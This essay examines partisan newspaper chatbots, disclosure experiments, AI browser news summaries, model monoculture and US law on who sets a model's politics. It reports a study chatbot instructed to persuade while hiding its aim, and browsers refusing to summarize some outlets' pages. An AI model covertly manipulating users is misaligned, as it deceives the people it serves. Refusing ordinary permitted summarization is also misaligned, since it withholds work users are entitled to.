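Correcting people afterwards also did little in a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked a book after talking to a chatbot and then learned which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. A notice at the bottom of a chatbot's answer might also come too late.

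### What the notice needs to tell people

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a newspaper. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the most effective prompt from Hackenburg's study, which told it to argue from facts and hide its aim. One group saw no notice. Another saw a label before and during the conversation saying that the chatbot was an AI. The third saw the same label and was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and which position it would argue for. This group was also shown the opening of the chatbot's prompt.

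| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label didn't protect readers from the slant, even though 97.8 percent of the people who saw it remembered it. That figure overstates how much attention they paid, since 29.5 percent of people who saw no label also reported seeing one. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave readers no new information. EU law now requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but on this evidence that won't protect readers from a political slant.

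People who saw the full notice mentally argued with the chatbot more and found it more manipulative, but they didn't leave early. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured tougher penalties for it, which gives a publisher a reason to keep its own notice vague.

Half the effect remained even though the warning was blunter than any a newspaper is likely to put on its own product. A notice like "This assistant reflects the Gazette's editorial outlook" would probably reduce the effect less. Participants also had to keep the warning on screen for at least ten seconds, and they learned from it that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of that disclosure from the effect of the rest of the warning, and a chatbot that argues openly would have no such instruction to disclose. Readers might also stop paying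 attention to a notice they see every day.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a warning needs to name a side. They had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no difference. A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against the participant's party reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect by 23 percent. Adding facts about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, along with a photo of him with a politician from the other party, brought the reduction to 28 percent.

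This may partly explain why the writing-assistant warnings failed. Dolan doesn't say whether they named the direction of the bias, and a person who knows only that a tool is biased doesn't know which way to correct for it. In the minimum wage example, warnings like "AI wrote this answer" and "AI can make biased claims" would probably do nothing. A warning like "This assistant opposes the minimum wage bill and will argue against it" has a better chance of working.

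The strongest warning also made people trust the chatbot less when it was right. The chatbot in this experiment had instructions to stay truthful and argue for the view most economists hold. Without a warning, 34 percent of people dropped their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22 percent of those who got the strongest warning. Similarly, a liberal who knows that a chatbot belongs to a conservative newspaper might reject its accurate account of the bill along with its opinion of the bill.

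### Readers who share the paper's politics

All the party warnings in that experiment told people that the chatbot was biased against their side. Most readers of a partisan newspaper presumably share its politics. A conservative who learns that a chatbot is conservative might take that as a reason to trust it.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, studied how people respond when a chatbot's slant fits or clashes with their values. The 336 participants discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that was neutral, argued for more spending or argued for less. All three versions used the same accurate facts, and the researchers didn't tell participants about any slant. On an eight-point scale, the chatbot that argued for more spending moved people 0.43 points further in that direction than the neutral one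 did. The one that argued for less didn't differ reliably from the neutral one.

Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position when its framing clashed with their values. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for less spending, 12 ended up wanting more spending. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, so the evidence for a backlash is a difference of three people. If the backlash is real, a clash of values works somewhat like a warning, which readers who agree with the slant don't get.

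Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer some reason for optimism. People who had been less supportive of the policy got angrier and argued back more, but the researchers found no sign that the full notice affected anger or arguing back differently for supporters and opponents. However, the notice came from researchers and concerned an unnamed campaign, and nobody in these studies learned that a newspaper they liked had told its chatbot to persuade them.

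### When a chatbot drops the label

Chatbots can also cite partisan sources without identifying them as partisan. In September 2026, analysts from NewsGuard published an audit in *Politico* of how seven general chatbots handle partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the 168 answers about elections cited at least one such site. A chatbot identified a cited site as partisan in only one answer. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent.

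Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. The prompts involved 12 particular sites, so answers to ordinary election questions might include fewer of them.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the audit, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

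A similar test by the US broadcaster NPR found much the same thing a month later. In the test, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all of them about McCann. About half of ChatGPT's answers in the test cited the same network of sites. According to Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), Google's products avoided promoting these sites, so it is possible for a chatbot to do the same. But NPR couldn't find out who runs the network, so a chatbot that cites it can't tell readers who owns it.

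A newspaper's chatbot that uses only its own archive won't cite the Kalamazoo Beacon, but the audit still matters to newspapers because general chatbots can cite their articles too. A reader who sees "according to the Gazette" in a ChatGPT answer learns the paper's name but not its politics, and the name helps only if the reader already knows the paper.

### What a reader can check

| Form of disclosure | What it lets a reader check | What it leaves hidden |
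|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's name | The paper's general politics, if the reader knows the paper | Whether the chatbot follows them |
| A line in the chat window | Which side the chatbot takes | Which facts it leaves out |
| A published system prompt | Instructions about topics, words and positions | Search filters, the model's own leanings, and whether this is the prompt in use |
| Labels on cited sources | Who owns each source, or how someone rates it | Sources the chatbot didn't use |
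| An answer to "Are you neutral?" | What the chatbot will admit | Anything it has orders to hide or doesn't know |

A published system prompt reveals the most, but few readers will read several pages of instructions. It is more useful to journalists and rival papers, who can run the same prompt and compare the answers. The notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment worked using a short extract, so a newspaper could show the two or three political sentences in the chat window and publish the rest elsewhere.

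Asking the chatbot whether it is slanted is the least reliable check. Some AI companies let a model keep its instructions confidential, and a model may call itself neutral because it has no information that the operator has restricted its sources. Readers also may not think to ask. When Fisher and colleagues had people look into unfamiliar political topics, 81 percent of the opening questions were about what the topic was, and only about 6 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion.

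Software could also point out a slant during the conversation, which is close to what Williams-Ceci thinks might work better than a warning beforehand. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Even after the researchers debriefed everyone, people who had used the interface rated the chatbot's advice as 0.34 SD more biased than the control group did, and intended to rely on it 0.43 SD less. These ratings and intentions don't show that the interface protected anyone's political opinions.

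### Declared lines and false claims of neutrality

Declaring a chatbot's slant can be worthwhile even if it barely reduces the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because someone conceals its purpose. If a reader knows that the right-leaning paper's chatbot opposes the minimum wage bill, hears its case and ends up agreeing, she has changed her mind knowing that it was arguing for one side. Respecting readers therefore requires making sure they know what the chatbot is doing, whether or not they resist it.

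Telling readers about the slant protects them better against opinions than against omissions. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. But readers can't argue with facts they never see. If the paper's chatbot declares its opposition to the bill and leaves out that economists disagree about it, a reader has reason to be suspicious but can't tell from the declaration what is missing.

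A chatbot that claims to be neutral while arguing for one side is harder to defend. DiGiuseppe and Robison think people's belief that chatbots are neutral may be part of why chatbots persuade them. A false claim of neutrality takes advantage of that belief and removes the reader's main reason to look for the other side. None of these experiments gave people the same slanted answers under an open declaration, no declaration and a claim of neutrality, so nobody knows how much influence the false claim adds.

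Some operators will sincerely claim that their model is neutral and be wrong. A newspaper might call its chatbot impartial because nobody gave it a political instruction, even though the archive it draws on covers shopkeepers far more than low-paid workers. Its readers would be no better warned than if the paper had lied. To find the problem, the paper would have to compare the chatbot's answers with coverage from outside its own archive.

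## Would one even-handed model make every outlet's news more alike?

One even-handed model behind many outlets would probably make their political positions more alike, and removing the model's own bias wouldn't prevent that. The size of the effect seems to depend on the product. When researchers had three AI browsers summarize news articles, one kept most of the slant and another removed more than a third of it. In a simulation of the Danish press, however, AI rewriting made some coverage more varied.

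Media scholars distinguish two ways a country's news can offer a variety of political views. With internal pluralism, a single outlet carries many views, as when a public broadcaster interviews both the government and the opposition about a bill. With external pluralism, the variety comes from different outlets taking different political positions, as in a town with a socialist paper and a conservative one. Someone who reads only one of those papers gets one side, but can easily buy the other, and each paper's journalists have a motive to catch the other's mistakes.

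The worry is that AI could replace external pluralism with a thin version of internal pluralism. If both papers in the minimum wage example used the same model with its balanced default, their readers might get much the same paragraph, with one sentence for supporters and one for critics. A good broadcaster at least finds people who hold each view and lets them argue. Each paper found the people it interviewed, low-paid workers for one and shopkeepers for the other, partly because of its politics, and the model's paragraph would have less room for them.

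### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

AI researchers have a similar set of distinctions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three kinds of pluralism in a model:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
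- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when instructed to.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

Suppose 60 percent of a state's residents want a higher minimum wage. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reader the arguments for and against raising it. A steerable model argues for a raise in a left-leaning paper's app and against one in a right-leaning paper's app. A distributional model supports a raise in about 60 of 100 separate conversations and opposes it in about 40, which is useful for simulating an opinion poll but an odd way to inform a reader.

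Overton pluralism is close to internal pluralism, while steerability lets operators create external pluralism. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also links steerability to variety among organizations. It found that, in one domain, models' outputs were similarly accurate, but the models differed widely in how well they followed the organization's way of deciding. A libertarian newspaper could have the same problem if it opposes the minimum wage on grounds of freedom of contract but its chatbot argues against it by citing restaurant closures.

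Someone has to set limits on each kind of model. An Overton-pluralistic model needs a list of reasonable views, and if the list is too generous, the model gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones. A steerable model needs limits on which perspectives it will adopt. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whether the judgments that define success are those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. An answer about gun control that seems balanced in Texas might not seem so in Japan.

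Current training methods may reduce variety in models' answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* presents evidence that standard alignment training makes a model's answers less representative of the range of views in a population. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* estimates that about half of the variety in answers, measured as entropy, is lost across several model families. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to offer several defensible views. If every newspaper used that model, readers would see more views in each answer, but the papers might become more alike.

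### How a shared model narrows the gap

A little arithmetic shows why the model's own bias matters less here than one might expect. Place each outlet at a position x on a line from left (negative) to right (positive). A model whose own answers sit at m pulls the outlet part of the way towards m:

new position = (1 − λ)x + λm

Here λ is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the outlet's own position disappears). If two outlets start at −1 and +1, the model is perfectly centred (m = 0) and λ = 0.4, the outlets end up at −0.6 and +0.6, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.2.

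If the model leans left, with m = −0.5, the outlets end up at −0.8 and +0.4. The right-leaning paper has moved three times as far as the left-leaning one, and its editors could fairly complain, but the gap is still 1.2. The term λm is the same for both outlets, so it cancels when the positions are subtracted, and the gap is always multiplied by 1 − λ. A developer that removes its model's political bias therefore treats the outlets more evenly, but their positions still converge by the same amount.

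The effect also compounds. A reporter might draft an article with AI, the paper's chatbot might rewrite it, and the reader's browser might summarize the result. If each step closes 40% of the remaining gap between two outlets, a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.43.

An operator that customizes the model changes m for its own paper. If one paper sets m to −1 and the other sets it to +1, neither moves. If the instructions make the model more partisan than the papers, with m at −2 and +2, the gap between the papers grows to 2.8.

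Crude instructions could also make outlets on the same side more alike. If two conservative papers at 0.6 and 1.4 both tell the model to answer as a conservative, and it takes that to mean 1, they end up at 0.76 and 1.24. The gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48, though both remain clearly on the right. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can flatten the views of the people they represent. Bućan and colleagues found that models handle familiar combinations of opinions better than unusual ones, which suggests that a free-market, socially liberal paper would lose the most.

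### When outlets share their mistakes

Newspapers that customize the same model can express different opinions and still make the same errors. When many decision-makers rely on one system, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when the shared system doesn't fail catastrophically.

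In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff, and the firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own staff would have ranked the candidates independently and might have caught a good one the algorithm ranked too low. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the staff, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had used it.

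Newspapers can all run the same story, so the hiring result applies to them only loosely. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also bounds the losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. The closest parallel in news is probably the search for stories. If two newsrooms use the same model to rank 10,000 leaked documents, both may miss the same story.

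In the pull model, outlets' published answers can come to share errors. After the pull, an outlet's error on a disputed figure is 0.6 times its original error plus 0.4 times the AI model's error. If the outlets' original errors and the AI model's error are all independent and have a variance of 1, the variance of each outlet's error falls to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so each outlet becomes more accurate. But the AI model's contribution is the same for every outlet, so the correlation between any two outlets' errors rises from 0 to 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.31.

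A reader who averages several outlets can cancel out their separate errors but not the shared one:

| Outlets the reader averages | Error variance without the model | Error variance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Someone who reads one newspaper gains from the model, but a fact-checker who compares ten is worse off, as is everyone who relies on that fact-checker. Giving each newspaper's chatbot a different political viewpoint changes nothing in this table if the model makes the same factual errors under every viewpoint.

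Buying models from different companies may help less than publishers hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers later became known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters.

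Some of this overlap would exist without any common influence, because some questions are hard for everyone. Human forecasters, for example, tend to be surprised by the same elections. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare. Predicting events also differs from answering questions from an archive, where the articles should prevent some errors.

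### What AI browsers do to fifteen outlets

The best evidence on real products comes from summaries that publishers don't control. Several web browsers now have a built-in assistant that summarizes the open page. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. Another model then rated the ideological bias of every article and summary on a scale from −2 to 2 and checked the summaries' facts.

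On average, the source article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The rest contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted, often background information or a quotation credited to the wrong person. A person checked a sample of 880 sentences and found outright inventions in about 1 percent.

Summaries were also calmer and less partisan than the articles. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56 percent got a less angry summary. About 30 percent of ideologically slanted articles got a less slanted summary, and 95 percent of neutral articles got a neutral one.

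The published counts allow a rough estimate of λ for each browser. If m is 0, λ is the share of the articles' total slant that is missing from the summaries.

| Browser | Supported sentences | Left-leaning articles toned down | Right-leaning articles toned down | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 83.4% | 21% | 19% | 0.06 |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 30% | 28% | 0.20 |
| Edge | 88.3% | 34% | 53% | 0.38 |

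Comet's λ is low because Comet added slant to some articles and removed it from others. Edge's λ is close to the 0.4 in the worked example, but Edge doesn't pull articles toward the exact centre. Between the articles and Edge's summaries, the number of left-leaning texts fell by a quarter and the number of right-leaning ones by almost half. These estimates come from a coarse scale. Xia and colleagues also compared each summary only with its own article, so they didn't measure whether different outlets' summaries of the same event resembled each other.

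All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41 percent versus 23 percent on average). Xia and colleagues read a small sample and think this reflects how journalists write, since praise is often flattering framing that a summary easily drops, while criticism tends to be the substance of the article. That doesn't fully explain Edge, which called its own summary "neutral" 6.6 percent of the time for pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent for pro-Democratic ones.

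Browsers also reduced variety within outlets. When a left-leaning outlet ran a right-leaning article, the summary was less slanted 62 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for right-leaning articles in centrist outlets. Guest columns that disagree with the paper therefore seem especially likely to have their slant weakened. When a browser introduced a slant into a neutral article, the slant usually matched the outlet's politics. This would also make each outlet more uniform, but it would preserve differences between outlets.

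These figures exclude Breitbart and ZeroHedge. Xia and colleagues had considered including them, but the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages. Someone who relies on browser summaries would therefore see nothing from such an outlet, rather than a version pulled towards the centre.

### How similar are different models' answers?

News can be alike in ways other than slant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

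Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request are bound to look similar. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8 for similarity, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of repetition. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity. Neither group compared the models with people, who may also compare time to a river when asked about it.

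Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers. That is encouraging for publishers, because they control the prompt. Rivers still appeared in four-fifths of the answers that the researchers' own 15 models gave to the plain request, so a publisher that says little about style or viewpoint should expect its chatbot to sound like everyone else's.

### AI rewriting in a simulated press

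In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) found that AI can make news coverage more or less alike, depending on how alike it already was. They took 104,761 Danish articles from 2022 and replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of them with AI-written ones. Each replacement was a rewrite of another article on the same topic, in the style of the outlet supposedly publishing it.

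Danish outlets print a lot of copy from the national news agency, Ritzau, so their coverage was already quite uniform, with an average similarity of 0.838. Rewriting made it more varied, and similarity fell to 0.809 when one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied half of the articles. Johansen and Baumann then left out articles that relied on Ritzau, which lowered the starting similarity to 0.762. Among the remaining articles, rewriting single articles with any of the three models they tried made coverage more alike.

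The pull model can't explain the first result, because it never moves outlets further apart when m is the same for all of them. It leaves out AI's own writing style. If ten papers print the same agency report and five switch to AI rewrites, at least two versions are now in circulation. The benefit may weaken as AI text accumulates. When half of the articles were replaced in each of three rounds, similarity gradually rose again to 0.821, mainly because a growing share of the comparisons were between two AI articles.

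Articles can differ in wording without differing in information. Given the same agency report, DeepSeek dropped 25 percent of the names of people, places and organizations, while the journalists who had adapted it dropped 12 percent. The settings that produced the most variety also tended to produce the most omissions.

A newspaper's chatbot often combines several articles, and the results for this task are closer to the original worry that news would become more alike. When the models merged two articles from the more varied press, coverage became more alike on political topics involving both of Denmark's main blocs than on topics involving only one. Merging two similar articles usually produced a distinctive article, but merging two that disagreed produced one nearer the middle.

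This was a simulation in which models copied randomly chosen articles. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) looked at published news and found that signs of AI writing had increased about tenfold in local media and almost ninefold in college media since the arrival of GPT models. It shows where newsrooms have adopted AI fastest, but not whether their coverage has become more alike.

### Calmer news or fewer choices?

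The value of a smaller gap between outlets depends partly on what disappears from their coverage. Partisan news can increase hostility between parties, and constant negativity drives some people away from news altogether. A reader who gets a calmer account of a Fox News or MSNBC article may still learn what happened and think a little less badly of the other side.

Tone carries information. Readers can infer from an angry article about a mayor's corruption that the journalist considers it serious, and open partisanship lets them see where the journalist stands. A neutral summary removes both signals. It can also leave out an unpopular view that later turns out to be right, along with the facts that only its supporters collected.

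The browser results are somewhat reassuring because flattering framing seemed to disappear more easily than substantive criticism. If that holds beyond the small sample, browsers mostly remove tone, which matters less than arguments or facts. The Danish results are more troubling because the rewrites lost names and figures. Nobody has yet tested whether calmer summaries make readers less hostile or merely less interested.

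Operator customization would restore some of the differences between outlets, but each reader could end up with an always available model that argues for one side and answers every objection. Variety among outlets benefits readers only if they encounter more than one outlet, or if outlets correct each other. In the experiment that let Americans choose a fact-checking bot, most liberals and most conservatives picked the one on their own side.

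Outlets also find it harder to correct each other. A newspaper can answer a rival's misleading editorial the next morning, but it never sees a misleading chatbot answer on one reader's phone. Newspapers have always offered readers one-sided arguments, and a chatbot's effect on opinions seems modest and often fades, so a chatbot that argues tirelessly for its outlet's views is hardly a catastrophe. Still, customization adds variety across the country as a whole, and an individual reader may see none of it.

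### If no model can be fully neutral

Some people think the search for an even-handed model is misguided. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some political views reject. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can fully know an answer's consequences or the intentions behind it. Models learn from people who have opinions, and randomness can make a model that is balanced on average slant a particular answer.

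Fisher, Appel and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An answer on the minimum wage that mentions the dispute among economists is closer to neutral than one that hides it, even if neither is perfect. This is a reply to anyone who concludes that every chatbot is biased anyway, so a publisher may as well choose the bias. Another reply the paper discusses is that neutrality may be possible in a narrower sense, as a rule about the reasons a developer gives for its choices. A developer could defend a balanced default by saying that people reasonably disagree, without claiming that the centre is correct.

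How far a model leans politically is hard to measure because people on the left and right would disagree about what counts as neutral. Comparing two outlets with each other doesn't require a neutral point, so people who disagree about whether a model is biased could still agree on whether it makes their newspapers more alike.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting all reasonable views or labelling a bias. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating every user alike or documenting the model's leanings. The last, neutrality through diversity, applies to the market. It resembles external pluralism, in that many systems with different biases coexist and people choose among them or compare them. It works only if users know each system's bias, which they usually don't, and if the systems differ,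 whereas most current models lean left.

Balancing every answer can conflict with neutrality through diversity, which requires different systems to give noticeably different answers to the same question. If every system presents all reasonable views, their answers should become nearly identical. As developers get better at balancing each answer, their products will differ less, unless operators can change the default.

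### Several voices in one window

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes, as a compromise, a chatbot that shows several personas side by side. Its mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, and users can change the number of personas and how much they differ. The aim is for people to compare arguments instead of accepting one finished answer.

A newspaper could adapt the idea without giving up its editorial line. The right-leaning paper's chatbot could give the paper's case against the minimum wage bill as the main answer, with the opposing case beside it or available on request. Showing both seems better, because readers who already agree with the paper have little reason to ask for the other side.

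Whether several voices help depends largely on who picks them. A newspaper could stage a debate that its own side always wins, which might persuade readers more than an editorial would because it looks fair. Readers who pick for themselves may choose opponents they can easily dismiss. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so four voices that secretly agree could be worse than one. Readers might also find several answers tiring, or learn to skip the persona that always objects.

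The proposal is based on a review of other research, and its designers haven't tested it on users. Its personas would also typically run on the same model. If the model has the wrong figure for job losses, the Skeptic and the Optimist may both repeat it, and a reader could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Readers would get more real variety if the other newspaper supplied the opposing view, using its own archive and instructions. The case for raising the minimum wage would then come from people who believe it and have interviewed the workers. However, rival publishers may not want to send each other readers, and two papers using the same model could still share its mistakes.

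## What does the law say about who sets a model's politics?

Democratic governments mostly let publishers and AI developers settle a chatbot's politics by contract. In the United States, the Constitution probably prevents the government from forcing a private chatbot to be politically balanced. The European Union restricts manipulation and requires AI labels, but doesn't regulate a newspaper's editorial line. Britain requires broadcasters to be impartial but lets newspapers take sides. China requires every public chatbot to uphold official values. Even the US government has considerable say over the politics of the chatbots it buys and runs itself.

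### The right to be unfair

In 1972, the Miami Herald published editorials opposing Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. A Florida law entitled candidates attacked by a newspaper to a free reply of equal prominence. The Herald refused to print Tornillo's reply, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the paper. The justices discussed at length the worry that a few owners had come to dominate the press. They still held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, leaves the treatment of public issues, "whether fair or unfair", to editors rather than the state.

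If a state required the right-leaning paper in the minimum wage example to put the case for the bill beside the case against it in every chatbot answer, the requirement would be much like Florida's reply law. The state could argue that a chatbot, unlike a printed page, has no space limit. But the Court said in *Tornillo* that Florida's law would fail even if a reply cost the paper nothing, because it intruded on the work of editors.

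American broadcasters once had weaker First Amendment protection. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court let the government require stations to cover both sides of public controversies, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. The FCC dropped that requirement in 1987, and the scarcity argument doesn't apply to chatbots because they don't need broadcast frequencies.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the idea of editorial judgment to social media. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts because legislators thought the platforms were silencing conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform makes expressive choices when it assembles other people's posts into a feed under its own standards, and that a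 state may not override those choices just to get what it considers a better balance of opinion.

A publisher can easily claim the same protection, since it chooses a chatbot's sources, topics, words and positions much as it chooses what to print. AI developers can claim it too. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that *Moody* protects developers' choices of training data, training goals and guardrails. If he is right, a state could not order Google to make Gemini more conservative, just as Florida could not order the Herald to print Tornillo's reply.

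In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform tells an AI model only to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model decide which posts qualify. On that reasoning, the First Amendment claim gets stronger the more a person has decided. An instruction such as "We oppose the bill. Argue against it" is a very clear editorial choice. A left-of-centre default that came from the training data, and that the developer has tried to remove, isn't obviously anybody's choice. The developer would do better to defend its decision to train for balance than the remaining slant.

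### When the publisher and the developer disagree

The First Amendment restrains governments, so neither Anthropic nor an operator can use it against the other. If Anthropic cut off a newspaper for breaking its usage policy, the newspaper could argue that Anthropic had misread the contract, but not that Anthropic had violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that a private company doesn't take on the government's constitutional duties just by hosting other people's speech. The newspaper would have to find another supplier or download a model and run it itself.

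Competition law sets one limit. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court ruled that news publishers couldn't use the First Amendment to defend an agreement that kept competitors out of their news agency. If the leading AI developers agreed to refuse conservative newspapers as customers, they could face a similar case. A single developer that chose its customers by their politics would be much harder to challenge under competition law.

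A state could try to require developers to serve publishers of every political outlook, much as phone companies must carry everyone's calls. The developers would probably cite *Moody* and argue that the state was forcing them to produce arguments they reject. It isn't clear who would win. Supplying a newspaper with a writing tool looks more like ordinary commerce than running a social media feed does, which helps the state. But a model that writes the paper's arguments does more than transmit them, which helps the developers.

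Officials also can't get around the First Amendment by pressuring the supplier. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. An official who threatened Google with an investigation unless it dropped the New York Post's chatbot would probably be violating the Post's rights, even though Google is free to drop the Post on its own.

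### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

All of this assumes that a model's output counts as speech, which American courts haven't settled. The first major case began after a 14-year-old Florida boy died by suicide. His mother sued Google and Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had been talking to. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, and compared its AI characters to those in video games, which already have such protection.

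In the May 2025 ruling, the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The title of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* overstates that ruling. Most of the claims went ahead. According to *The Listener’s First Amendment*, the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

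A Georgia court took a different approach in the same month. ChatGPT had generated, for a journalist, a false claim that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court applied ordinary defamation law, as it would to a publisher, and ruled for OpenAI. A chatbot's output can therefore be treated like a publisher's speech and still be subject to the law, since newspapers can lose libel cases.

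EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if model output had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. FIRE, a free speech group, adds in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in the Florida case that private litigants could use lawsuits to make developers remove views the litigants dislike. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) concludes that many outputs are protected, though not necessarily all.

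Neither court case involved politics or a publisher. A newspaper would have a stronger claim than Character Technologies did, because it can point to an editorial decision behind the answer as well as readers who want to receive it. The claim looks weakest for a slant that nobody at the paper intended, such as one from a lopsided archive. Even then, a state that ordered the paper to correct the slant would have to decide what balanced coverage looks like, which *Tornillo* doesn't allow.

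### The government as a customer

The US government has much more freedom when it is spending its own money. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and it must be ideologically neutral. The main rule, quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, is that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

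Because of that exception, the order doesn't ban political viewpoints outright. A model may argue against the minimum wage if the user asks it to, and arguably also if the user can easily find out that it has instructions to. The order does restrict hidden instructions, so it is stricter on this point than OpenAI's Model Spec, which lets an operator give the model a political viewpoint without telling the user.

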